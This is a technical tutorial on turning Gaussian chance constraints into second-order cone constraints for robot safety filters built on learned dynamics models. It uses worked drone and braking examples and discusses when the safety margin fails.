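# Gaussian chance constraints as second-order cone programs: when the safety margin for a learned dynamics model holds and when it fails

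## Safety margins for models learned from data

A safety margin is the gap a controller keeps between the outcome it predicts and a limit the machine must not cross. The controller makes this prediction with a model of how the machine moves, which engineers often fit to data. The fitted coefficients have some error, so the margin must be wide enough to allow for it. The width needed depends on how large the errors can be and how often large ones occur.

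In *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters*, Vahs, Choi and colleagues (2026) flew a 41-gram quadrotor with a 23-gram payload on a cable around a square course past three obstacles. They did not give the controller the cable's length, which was 52 centimetres. The controller started with every length from 30 to 90 centimetres equally likely and narrowed the range using measurements of the swinging payload. The drone could pass over one of the obstacles, but only if the cable was short enough for the payload to clear it too. It took a longer route until the estimate had dropped below 60 centimetres, after the second lap. The drone hit nothing in any of the runs.

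Ignoring the uncertainty can make a controller unsafe. Vahs and colleagues simulated a quadrotor under a height limit, drawing its mass and rotational inertia at random from up to 50% above or below their nominal values. A controller that treated the nominal values as exact stayed safe in 10 of 100 simulations. A controller that learned the values in flight and checked each plan against a sample of the values still plausible stayed safe in all 100.

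### States, actions and safe sets

The *state* of a machine is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as its position, speed and tilt. An *action* is a command to it, such as a thrust or a steering angle. A *dynamics model* is a function that predicts the next state, or the state's rate of change, from the present state and the action taken:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, \theta).$$

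Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ is the action, and $\theta$ contains the model's parameters, such as a mass, a cable length, or a friction constant.

The *safe set* contains the states that the designer allows, often written as $h(x) \ge 0$, where $h$ might be the distance to the nearest obstacle. Many authors use the term more strictly, for the states from which the machine can keep satisfying this constraint. A car one metre from a wall at full speed satisfies the constraint but is outside the stricter set, because no action can stop it in time.

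A *safety filter* is a program that takes an action proposed by a person or another program and changes it as little as possible to satisfy a safety constraint. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on assisting racing drivers, describes a filter that monitors the car continuously and intervenes only when the proposed action would compromise future safety. Such a filter is only as reliable as its predictions. For one common type of filter, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the world, lists three conditions for keeping the system safe, which are valid dynamics, a safe starting state and commands the machine can carry out.

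Learning the dynamics from data can help when the equations of motion from physics don't describe a system accurately enough. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm. The textbook equations leave out contact with the surroundings, the builder may know the moments of inertia and centres of mass only roughly, and mechanical stress changes the arm over time. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, points out that self-driving cars, delivery robots and camera drones must also cope with situations that nobody specified in advance, unlike robots on a factory floor arranged to prevent surprises.

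Treating fitted coefficients as exact can make unsafe states appear safe. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (Liu, Cho and Choi, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulated system with six unknown coefficients, fitted to 20 noisy measurements from a single trajectory. The paper computes the set of starting states from which the system could stay out of a forbidden disc. With the fitted values treated as exact, the set included states from which the system could not avoid the disc. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty in the coefficients produced a set that lay inside the true one. However, Liu, Cho and Choi chose true coefficients from within the region their method allows for, where their proof already guarantees that the computed set lies inside the true one. The example therefore shows what can go wrong without the allowance, but does not test the allowance itself.

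### Describing an error with numbers

A designer needs a probability distribution for the error to size such an allowance. The distribution's *mean* is the average error, and its *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the error. A *quantile* is the value that the error stays below with a given probability, such as 95% for the 95% quantile. *Covariance* measures how much two errors rise and fall together.

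A *Gaussian*, or normal, distribution is a bell curve fully determined by its mean and variance. Suppose a model predicts that a drone will stop 10 centimetres short of a wall, but errors in the estimated mass and thrust each shift the stopping point by a Gaussian amount with mean zero. The shift has a standard deviation of 3 centimetres for the mass error and 4 centimetres for the thrust error. If the two errors are independent, their variances add to 9 + 16 = 25, so the total shift has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The wall is two standard deviations from the predicted stopping point, so the drone hits it with a probability of 2.3%.

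If both errors instead come from one faulty sensor and rise and fall exactly together, their covariance is 3 × 4 = 12. The variance of the total error includes this covariance twice, so it is 9 + 16 + 24 = 49. The standard deviation of the total becomes 7 centimetres and the probability of a collision becomes 7.7%, although the individual standard deviations are still 3 and 4 centimetres.

A designer who tolerates a 5% chance of collision can calculate the required safety margin from the 95% quantile of a Gaussian, which lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Here 1.645 is the *multiplier*, $k$, and the *safety margin* is $k$ times the standard deviation of the quantity that matters for safety, in this case the stopping point. The margin is 8.2 centimetres with independent errors, so the plan passes, but the shared fault raises it to 11.5 centimetres and the plan fails.

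The figure 1.645 comes from the Gaussian distribution. Another distribution with the same variance can have a different quantile, and the difference tends to be greatest far from the mean. A Gaussian error is more than five standard deviations above its mean about three times in ten million. *Heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls only as a power of their size, are that large far more often. NIST's *Normal Distribution*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, recommends checking that data are normal before using statistical tests that assume normality, and the same advice applies to a safety margin that assumes Gaussian errors.

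### A wrong coefficient and fresh noise

Prediction errors have two sources, which require different calculations. *Parameter uncertainty*, often called epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about coefficients that are fixed but unknown. For example, if the payload mass in the model is too low, it is too low at every step of the flight. *Process noise*, often called aleatoric uncertainty, is new randomness at each step, such as wind that pushes left now and right a moment later.

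More data reduces parameter uncertainty, which is described by the *posterior*, the distribution over the coefficients given the data. In the simplest case, the average of $N$ independent measurements has a standard deviation $\sqrt{N}$ times smaller than that of one measurement, so a hundred measurements cut it to a tenth. More data does not reduce the randomness of disturbances such as wind. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models that predict an environment, concludes that limited knowledge is a reason to gather information or restrict operation, while irreducible randomness can require cautious control even after more data is collected.

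The difference also changes how fast errors build up. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, use a one-line example:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + \theta + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is ordinary noise and $\theta$ is an unknown offset with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. One version of the system draws $\theta$ once and keeps it. The other draws a new $\theta_t$ at every step. One step ahead, the two give identical predictions.

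Ten steps ahead, a constant offset spreads the state more widely than offsets drawn independently at each step. The constant offset has by then added $\theta(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^{9})$, or about $8.0\,\theta$, to the state, and this contribution has a standard deviation of about $8.0\,\sigma$. Independent offsets partly cancel one another. The variances of their contributions add to $\sigma^2(1 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{18})$, or about $6.6\,\sigma^2$, which gives a standard deviation of about $2.57\,\sigma$. Over a long run, the two standard deviations approach $20\,\sigma$ and $3.2\,\sigma$. The 20,000 trajectories that Hewing and colleagues simulated show the same gap in spread.

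For a prediction ten steps ahead, a designer who mistakes the constant offset for noise would set a 5% margin of $1.645 \times 2.57\,\sigma = 4.2\,\sigma$. The true standard deviation is $8.0\,\sigma$, so the margin covers only about half a standard deviation, and the real chance of crossing the limit is about 30% (ignoring $w_t$). The designer could not detect this mistake from the one-step errors, which is one reason a low average one-step error cannot establish that a plan is safe.

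Standard prediction methods for Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions, often mistakenly treated successive steps as independent. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, also found that earlier work had wrongly assumed this independence. Other methods ignore parameter uncertainty. *Scenario-based Stochastic MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics* (2022) describes a common procedure in which the designer fits one set of coefficients by regression and then guards only against the noise.

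### Why accept any chance of failure

When errors have a known maximum, robust control rules out collisions entirely by planning for the worst case. But Scampicchio and colleagues note that the assumption of bounded noise can be restrictive and that the resulting controllers can be overly cautious. Planning for a very wide range of possibilities can even make a controller perform worse. In the quadrotor simulations above, a controller that planned for the full range of masses and inertias without learning from the flight stayed safe in only 74 of 100 simulations, and its tracking error was more than twice that of the controller that learned. According to Vahs and colleagues, this was probably because it could not stabilise the drone across so wide a range.

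With a Gaussian error there is no worst case to plan for, because the bell curve never reaches zero. Hewing and Zeilinger (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems using Probabilistic Reachable Sets*, state the consequence: in general, a controller can satisfy a limit with certainty only if the disturbances are bounded. A *chance constraint* asks for less. It requires the condition to hold with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$:

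$$\Pr[\,h(x) \ge 0\,] \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed violation probability. The designer has to say what period $\varepsilon$ refers to, since unbounded noise will almost surely push the state out of any bounded region sooner or later, as *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) observes. The value itself is a judgement about acceptable risk. The drone experiments and the example of the forbidden disc both used 10%. A vehicle among pedestrians would need a far smaller figure, and for small $\varepsilon$ the answer depends heavily on the far tail of the distribution, where data are scarcest.

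Chance constraints came from the oil business. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper set them out in 1959 in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, and Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) described their origin in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*. Standard Oil of New Jersey needed a schedule for making, storing and distributing heating oil, and demand depended on the weather. The first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game who always chose the most damaging move, but this "clairvoyant malevolence" did not seem to suit the weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some cold spells would require more oil than it could supply, as had already happened several times. The planners therefore wanted a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

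A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a given probability, which is hard for a computer to handle directly. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) showed that, under certain conditions, a problem with such constraints can be replaced by an equivalent one with no random elements. Such replacements are rare. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) explains that even simple-looking chance constraints can be intractable, and names a linear condition with Gaussian coefficients as the simplest exception. In that case, the chance constraint becomes a second-order cone constraint, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

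### Proofs, simulations and real errors

Nemirovski and Shapiro also remark that a chance constraint requires the designer to know the distribution, which "in practice is not always easy". For a controller with a learned model, this raises the questions of which assumptions make the stated probability correct and what the real probability of crossing the limit is when those assumptions fail.

A proof that a safety margin holds applies only to systems that meet the proof's assumptions. The guarantee of Vahs and colleagues holds if the controller samples its coefficients from their true distribution, which they acknowledge their finite sample only approximates. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) prove that their predicted regions contain every state the system can reach. They assume that, wherever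 the neural network counts as certain, its average prediction is correct and it does not understate the noise. Checking whether a particular network on a particular robot meets this assumption requires measurement.

In a simulation, researchers define the true system, so they can break one assumption at a time and measure the effect. The usual measure is the *violation rate*, the share of time steps or of whole runs in which the system crossed the limit. *Stochastic MPC with robustness to bounded parametric uncertainty* (2022) reports a test that widens the gap between the controller's model and the simulated system in stages, runs 1,000 noise sequences at each stage, and records how often the constraint held at the worst time step. However, researchers can test only the departures they thought to program, and the number of runs limits how precisely they can estimate the violation rate. A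 hundred runs without a violation are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 3%.

Records from real machines show which departures from a model's assumptions actually occur. A useful measure is *coverage*, the share of true values that fall inside the model's stated intervals. If intervals meant to hold 95% of the values hold only 80%, the model is overconfident, whatever the cause. The drone with the hanging payload is a small example of a failed assumption. Air from the rotors damped the swing, and Vahs and colleagues initially assumed a damping coefficient between 0 and 0.1, but the estimate settled near 0.15. When they left damping out of the model, the estimated cable length was too long and the drone never took its shortcuts. When they included damping, the estimate was too short, which is the dangerous error when a drone is about to fly over an obstacle, although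 the true length was still within the range the controller allowed for.

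## From a Gaussian probability constraint to a second-order cone

In the example of the drone and the wall, the plan was fixed, so the standard deviation of the stopping point was a single number. A controller has to choose its action, and the action changes the standard deviation. For example, braking harder relies more on a brake whose strength is uncertain. The safety margin therefore depends on the action, and the constraint must account for this while the controller searches for an action.

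### The derivation

Let $\theta$ be the vector of uncertain coefficients. It is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The safety condition is linear in $\theta$:

$$\theta^\top a(u) \le b, \qquad a(u) = a_0 + A u.$$

Here $b$ is the limit, and $a(u)$ contains the weight that each coefficient receives when the controller takes action $u$. The weights are affine in $u$, that is, a constant plus a linear term. If the limit is uncertain, as the position of a wall might be, the designer can add it to $\theta$ with weight −1.

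A Gaussian vector can be written as $\theta = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} z$, where the entries of $z$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix whose square is $\Sigma$. Substituting this gives

$$\theta^\top a(u) = \mu^\top a(u) + z^\top \Sigma^{1/2} a(u).$$

The last term is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian too, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights. The left-hand side therefore has mean $m(u) = \mu^\top a(u)$ and standard deviation

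$$s(u) = \|\Sigma^{1/2} a(u)\| = \sqrt{a(u)^\top \Sigma\, a(u)},$$

where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the probability into a value of $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian:

$$\Pr[\theta^\top a(u) \le b] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b - m(u)}{s(u)}\right).$$

Because $\Phi$ always increases, this probability is at least $1-\varepsilon$ exactly when the fraction is at least $k = \Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$. Multiplying by $s(u)$ gives the result:

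$$\mu^\top a(u) + k\,\|\Sigma^{1/2} a(u)\| \le b.$$

If $s(u)$ is zero, the division is not allowed, but the outcome is then certain and the formula correctly reduces to $m(u) \le b$.

Lobo, Vandenberghe and colleagues (1998) derive the formula this way in *Applications of second-order cone programming* for linear programs with uncertain coefficients. They also apply it to share portfolios, where $\theta$ contains the price changes and the constraint limits the probability of a large loss. An action satisfies the formula if and only if it meets the chance constraint, and an action that satisfies it with equality breaks the limit with probability exactly $\varepsilon$.

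### Why the allowed probability must not exceed one half

A set of actions is convex if every weighted average of two actions in the set is also in the set. Convexity matters to a controller because a solver that finds the best action among those nearby has also found the best action overall.

Take two admissible actions $u$ and $u'$ and blend them in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. The weights $a(u)$ blend in the same proportions because they are affine, and so does the mean. By the triangle inequality, the length of a blend of two vectors is at most the blend of their lengths, so

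$$s(\lambda u + (1-\lambda)u') \le \lambda\, s(u) + (1-\lambda)\, s(u').$$

Multiplying by $k$ preserves this inequality if $k \ge 0$, which holds when $\varepsilon \le 1/2$. The left-hand side of the constraint at the blended action is then at most the same blend of its values at the two original actions. Both values are within the limit, so the blended action is admissible. At $\varepsilon = 1/2$, $k$ is zero and the constraint only requires the mean to stay within the limit.

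When $\varepsilon$ is above 1/2, $k$ is negative and the inequality reverses, so the feasible set may not be convex. Suppose an actuator has an unknown effect $\theta$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it is equally likely to push either way, and the controller needs $\theta u \le -1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.7$, the multiplier is −0.524 and the constraint becomes $|u| \ge 1.91$. Both $u = 1.91$ and $u = -1.91$ have at least a 30% chance of meeting the requirement, but their average, $u = 0$, has no chance.

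Henrion, in *Structural Properties of Linear Probabilistic Constraints*, credits the convexity result to 1963 papers by Van de Panne and Popp and by Kataoka, and analyzes the admissible set for $\varepsilon$ above 1/2. If $a(u)$ can take any value and $b$ is negative, as in the actuator example, the set is non-convex for every such $\varepsilon$. If $b$ is zero or positive, the set becomes convex again once $\varepsilon$ is so large that every action qualifies. A safety constraint would hardly ever allow failure more than half the time, so the restriction on $\varepsilon$ limits a designer little.

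### What the solver receives

A second-order cone program minimises a linear function subject to constraints of the form

$$\|G u + g\| \le c^\top u + d.$$

The name comes from the set of points $(y, t)$ with $\|y\| \le t$, which has the shape of an ice-cream cone when $y$ has two entries. Moving the mean to the right-hand side of the chance constraint and inserting $a(u) = a_0 + Au$ puts it in this form, with

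$$G = k\Sigma^{1/2}A, \quad g = k\Sigma^{1/2}a_0, \quad c = -A^\top\mu, \quad d = b - \mu^\top a_0.$$

These are ordinary arrays of numbers, and the solver never handles a probability. A programmer can replace $\Sigma^{1/2}$ with $L^\top$, where $L$ is the triangular Cholesky factor with $LL^\top = \Sigma$, because this leaves the length unchanged.

A safety filter also has to stay close to a proposed action $u_p$, and that distance is not linear in $u$. The usual remedy is to minimise a new variable $t$ subject to $\|u - u_p\| \le t$, which is another cone constraint. Lobo and colleagues report that solvers typically need between 5 and 50 iterations, almost regardless of problem size, although the worst-case bound grows with the square root of the size. In *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021)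 put a safety constraint learned from data into this form for a simulated car. Solving the program took an average of 7.4 milliseconds per time step on a laptop, fast enough to run while driving.

### A braking example

A car is closing on the vehicle ahead. If it brakes by an amount $u$, its closing speed becomes $\theta_1 - \theta_2 u$, where $\theta_1$ is the closing speed without braking and $\theta_2$ is the speed that each unit of braking removes. The closing speed after braking must be at most 0.5 m/s. Based on past data, $\theta_1$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2, $\theta_2$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the two are independent.

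The weights are $a(u) = (1, -u)$, so the closing speed has mean $2 - u$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.01u^2}$. A controller that ignored the uncertainty would set $2 - u = 0.5$ and choose $u = 1.5$. The true closing speed would then exceed the limit half the time.

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the multiplier is 2.326 and the constraint is

$$2.326\sqrt{0.04 + 0.01u^2} \le u - 1.5.$$

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives $0.946u^2 - 3u + 2.034 \ge 0$, whose left side has roots at about 0.98 and 2.19. The root at 0.98 is a false solution introduced by squaring. The right-hand side of the original constraint is negative there, and the car would meet the limit only 1% of the time. The smallest sufficient braking is therefore $u = 2.19$. The mean closing speed is then −0.19 m/s, so the gap grows slowly on average, and adding the margin of 0.69 m/s gives exactly 0.5 m/s.

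A margin calculated once and then held fixed would be too small. At $u = 1.5$, the standard deviation is 0.25 and the margin is 0.58, so the braking would be set to 2.08. But the extra braking raises the standard deviation to 0.29, so the chance of breaking the limit is 2.2%, more than twice the allowed 1%.

Lobo and colleagues also show that a worst-case requirement leads to the same kind of constraint. The designer draws an ellipsoid of possible coefficients around $\mu$ and requires the condition to hold for all of them. If the ellipsoid extends $k$ standard deviations in every direction, this requirement is identical to the chance constraint. In the braking example, the worst case in the ellipse is a car closing at 2.31 m/s with brakes at 83% of their expected strength, and braking by 2.19 brings its closing speed to exactly 0.5 m/s. The ellipse contains only 93.3% of the probability,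 yet the limit holds with probability 99% because many points outside the ellipse also satisfy it, such as those with stronger brakes than expected.

### When no action is safe enough

Lowering $\varepsilon$ raises $k$, and the car has to brake harder:

| Multiplier $k$ | Allowed probability $\varepsilon$ | Smallest sufficient braking $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 2.326 | 1% | 2.19 |
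| 3 | 0.13% | 2.45 |
| 5 | 3 in 10 million | 3.53 |
| 8 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.44 |
| 9 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 16.1 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | none |

At $k = 10$, the constraint requires the margin $\sqrt{4 + u^2}$ to be at most $u - 1.5$, which is impossible because the margin is larger than $u$ for any amount of braking. Each extra unit of braking lowers the mean by 1 m/s, but for hard braking it also adds almost $0.1k$ to the margin. Once $k$ reaches 10, the ratio of the mean of $\theta_2$ to its standard deviation, no amount of braking satisfies the constraint.

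The same limit follows from the probabilities. A Gaussian $\theta_2$ is negative with probability 8 × 10⁻²⁴, in which case the brakes would speed the car up. No amount of braking can reduce the probability of failure to that figure or below. Real brakes don't push a car forward, so the limit in this example results from the Gaussian assigning probability to physically impossible values of $\theta_2$.

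The limit matters in practice when the brake's effect is less certain. If the standard deviation of $\theta_2$ were 0.5, the ratio would be 2 and no amount of braking could meet the 1% requirement. The 5% requirement would need braking of about 8.5, more than four times the 1.96 in the table. Actuator limits can also make the constraint infeasible at a much smaller $k$. If the original car could brake by at most 3, it would have no admissible action for $k$ above 4.16, which corresponds to a violation probability of about 16 in a million.

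Castañeda and colleagues prove an exact test for whether any admissible action exists, assuming actions can be arbitrarily large. In the notation above, the test uses the smallest eigenvalue of $G^\top G - cc^\top$. If it is negative, there is a direction in which the predicted outcome improves faster than the margin grows, and a large enough action in that direction satisfies the constraint. In the braking example, the matrix is the single number $0.01k^2 - 1$, which is negative exactly when $k$ is below 10. If the eigenvalue is zero or positive, an admissible action exists only if the predicted outcome already has enough room. A car falling back from the vehicle ahead at 2 m/s, with the same standard deviations, could satisfy the constraint at $k = 12$ by doing nothing.

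Without the margin, a linear safety constraint on an unbounded action fails in this way only if the action has no effect on the safety quantity. Adding the margin can therefore leave a controller with no action that satisfies the constraint. *Learning Piecewise Residuals of Control Barrier Functions for Safety of Switching Systems* (2024) raises the same concern for machines that switch between different dynamics, and derives similar conditions.

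Better data can restore feasibility by shrinking $\Sigma$. In the car simulation by Castañeda and colleagues, each run with the cone constraint stopped when no wheel force satisfied it, and the data from that run went into the model for the next. After seven runs and 189 data points, the controller had an admissible force at every step. The program always became infeasible before the car became unsafe, so infeasibility served as a warning, although a real car can't be stopped as easily as a simulation.

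A designer can also look for the highest probability of safety that some action can achieve. *Inverse Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does this for power grids with uncertain renewable generation. The method starts with a probability that is too high to achieve, solves a cone program to measure how much the constraints are violated, and lowers the probability until they are satisfied. In a standard 14-node test grid, raising the required probability for one transmission line lowered the highest achievable probability for another. A designer who requires near-certainty for one constraint may therefore have to accept a lower probability for others.

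### What the equivalence assumes

The formula gives the stated probability under three assumptions:

1. There is one condition, and it is linear in the uncertain coefficients. For a fixed action, the weights $a(u)$ can depend on $u$ in any way. They need to be affine only so that the constraint has the cone form, which also makes it convex.
2. The coefficients are jointly Gaussian, which is a stronger requirement than each being Gaussian separately. Suppose $\theta_1$ is a standard Gaussian and $\theta_2$ equals $\theta_1$ or $-\theta_1$, depending on a coin toss. Each is Gaussian and their covariance is zero, so the formula for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ puts the limit for their sum at $2.326\sqrt{2} = 3.29$. But the sum is $2\theta_1$ half the time and zero otherwise, and it exceeds 3.29 with probability 2.5%.
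3. The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ are correct, given all the data the controller used to choose the action. If the true standard deviation is one and a half times the stated one, a margin of 2.326 stated standard deviations covers only 1.55 true ones, and the probability of breaking the limit rises from 1% to 6%.

The constraint can keep its cone form under some weaker assumptions. Henrion shows that a wider family of distributions, including multivariate versions of Student's t, gives the same formula with a different value of $k$. In *Two-sided linear chance constraints and extensions*, Lubin, Bienstock and Vielma (2016) discuss the case where the designer knows only that $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ lie within certain sets. The constraint must then hold for every mean and covariance in those sets, and it remains tractable if a computer can efficiently optimize linear functions over the sets.

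### Conditions without an exact cone form

Products of uncertain terms arise as soon as a controller plans two steps ahead. If the model is $x_{t+1} = \theta x_t + u_t$, the state after two steps is $\theta^2 x_0 + \theta u_0 + u_1$, and the square of a Gaussian is not Gaussian. With $x_0 = 1$, no action, and a Gaussian $\theta$ with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, the state after two steps has mean 1.04 and standard deviation 0.404, so the formula for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives a limit of 1.98. The true probability of exceeding that limit is 2.1% rather than the intended 1%, because squaring makes the upper tail heavier than a Gaussian's. The formula is exact for the first step of this model but only approximate afterwards, even if the distribution of $\theta$ is known.

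Lubin and colleagues met a similar difficulty in power grids, where a line's capacity limits the sum of two squared flows. The constraint is still convex when only one flow is uncertain, but they had to use an approximation when both are.

Two-sided conditions, such as staying between the walls of a corridor, are linear but do not have a single multiplier. A drone in the middle of the corridor can hit either wall, so it needs 2.576 standard deviations of clearance on each side to keep the total collision probability at 1%. If it flies near one wall and the other is far away, 2.326 are enough. Lubin and colleagues prove that such a constraint is convex for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2, and they approximate it with cone constraints. A one-sided constraint at level $\varepsilon$ for each wall can allow a total probability of up to $2\varepsilon$. They prove that adding a third constraint, which for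 $\varepsilon = 0.01$ requires the corridor to be at least 5.15 standard deviations wide, limits the total to $1.25\varepsilon$. A designer who needs 1% can therefore set $\varepsilon$ to 0.8% in all three constraints.

When several conditions must all hold, the formula works for each one separately but does not give the probability that they all hold together. For example, two independent conditions that each hold with probability 99% hold together with probability about 98%. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, call a requirement on this joint probability a joint chance constraint. They give an example with two conditions and nine possible outcomes in which the admissible set is not convex. Problems with joint chance constraints are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently.

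## Controllers that use the cone constraint with a learned model

The braking example took the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ as given. A learning controller must estimate both from measurements. It also needs a condition that keeps the machine safe over time and is linear in the uncertain coefficients, because otherwise the cone constraint is not exact.

### From measurements to a mean and a covariance

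Suppose every measurement is a weighted sum of the unknown coefficients plus noise, $y_i = a_i^\top\theta + \text{noise}$, where the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_n^2$ and independent from one measurement to the next. The designer starts from a *prior*, the distribution of $\theta$ before the data, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. If the rows of a matrix $W$ contain the weights $a_i$ and $y$ contains the measurements, the posterior is also Gaussian, with

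$$\Sigma = \Big(\Sigma_0^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}W^\top W\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \Sigma\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0 + \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}W^\top y\Big).$$

This is Bayesian linear regression. The model has to be linear only in its coefficients. Each coefficient can multiply any known function of the state and action, called a feature, such as the square of the speed for air resistance.

In the braking example, suppose the prior has the earlier means (2 and 1) and standard deviations (0.2 and 0.1). The car tests a braking of 2 once, using a speed sensor whose noise has variance 0.02. The model predicted a closing speed of 0, but the sensor reads 0.2 m/s. The formulas give posterior means of 2.08 and 0.96, variances of 0.024 and 0.006, and a covariance of 0.008. The smallest braking that meets the 1% requirement falls from 2.19 to 1.95, because the test shrank the safety margin from 0.69 to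 0.29 m/s, which more than offset the higher estimate of closing speed.

The test created the covariance, since the two errors were independent before it. If the car was really closing faster than estimated, the brakes must also have been stronger than estimated, or the sensor would have shown a higher speed. Keeping only the two variances to save memory would give a required braking of 2.20, slightly more than before the test.

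Repeating the test at $u = 2$ very many times would remove almost all uncertainty about the result of that braking. The standard deviation at any other braking $u$ would still be $0.07\,|u - 2|$, because the data would not distinguish a fast car with strong brakes from a slow car with weak ones.

Linear regression needs features, so the designer has to know the form of the equations. Gaussian process regression needs only a *kernel* $\kappa(x, x')$, which specifies the covariance between the unknown function's values at two inputs. Most kernels decrease with distance, so that nearby inputs have similar outputs. Let $K$ contain the kernel values for all pairs of measured inputs, and $\kappa_*$ those between the measured inputs and a new input $x_*$. With a prior mean of zero, the function's value at $x_*$ has posterior mean and variance

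$$m_* = \kappa_*^\top(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad s_*^2 = \kappa(x_*, x_*) - \kappa_*^\top(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\kappa_*.$$

Bayesian linear regression is the special case $\kappa = a^\top\Sigma_0\,a'$. In the braking example, $\kappa(u, u') = 0.04 + 0.01uu'$. Applying the formulas to the differences from the prior prediction gives the same answers as before.

Once the designer has fixed the kernel and the noise level, the variance depends only on where the measurements were taken, not on the measured values $y$. A badly chosen kernel can therefore produce a safety margin that is too small.

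### A safety condition that is linear in the action

For a safe set $h(x) \ge 0$, a *control barrier function* is a function $h$ for which some action always satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The condition limits how fast the machine may approach the boundary and forbids it to cross. If it always holds, $h$ never falls below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which stays positive. Take $h$ to be the gap to the vehicle ahead and $\alpha$ to be 0.5 per second. At a gap of 10 metres the car may close at up to 5 m/s, and at 1 metre at up to 0.5 m/s, the limit in the braking example.

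In a *control-affine* system, the action enters the dynamics linearly:

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u.$$

Here $f$ is the drift, the motion without any action, and $g$ is the effect of the action. By the chain rule, $\dot h = \nabla h^\top f + \nabla h^\top g\,u$, so the barrier condition becomes

$$\nabla h^\top f(x) + \nabla h^\top g(x)\,u + \alpha h(x) \ge 0.$$

For a known model, the barrier condition is one linear inequality in $u$, so a safety filter only has to solve a quadratic program, minimising a squared distance subject to linear constraints. For a learned model, the uncertain coefficients $\theta$ are the entries of $f$ and $g$ at the current state. The weights $a(u)$ come from the gradient $\nabla h$ and the action, and the limit $b$ is $\alpha h(x)$. If the posterior of $f$ and $g$ is Gaussian, the chance constraint on the barrier condition is exactly the cone constraint derived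 above.

Most of this work assumes that a barrier function $h$ is given. Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics* that engineers commonly know what class of system they have but not its masses or drag. The paper leaves finding a suitable $h$ to future work. If $h$ is only the distance to a wall, the filter can let the system reach a state from which no available braking satisfies the condition.

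### Learning what the action does

Earlier learning controllers often assumed that the action's effect was known and learned only the drift, but an error in the machine's modelled mass makes both wrong. *Gaussian Process-based Min-norm Stabilizing Controller for Control-Affine Systems with Uncertain Input Effects* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem for stability, which means bringing the machine to a target state and holding it there. The controller uses a *control Lyapunov function* $V$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. It requires $\dot V \le -\lambda V$, so that $V$ shrinks exponentially. This condition has the same form as the barrier condition, with the inequality sign reversed.

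A rough nominal model predicts $\dot V$ with an error $\Delta$ that is affine in the action:

$$\Delta(x, u) = \Delta_1(x) + \Delta_2(x)u.$$

The controller can measure the total but not the two parts. Castañeda and colleagues therefore fit one Gaussian process to the total, with a compound kernel that reflects its structure. For a single action it is

$$\kappa_c = \kappa_1(x, x') + \kappa_2(x, x')\,u u'.$$

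This is the covariance that $\Delta$ would have if $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ were independent Gaussian processes with kernels $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$.

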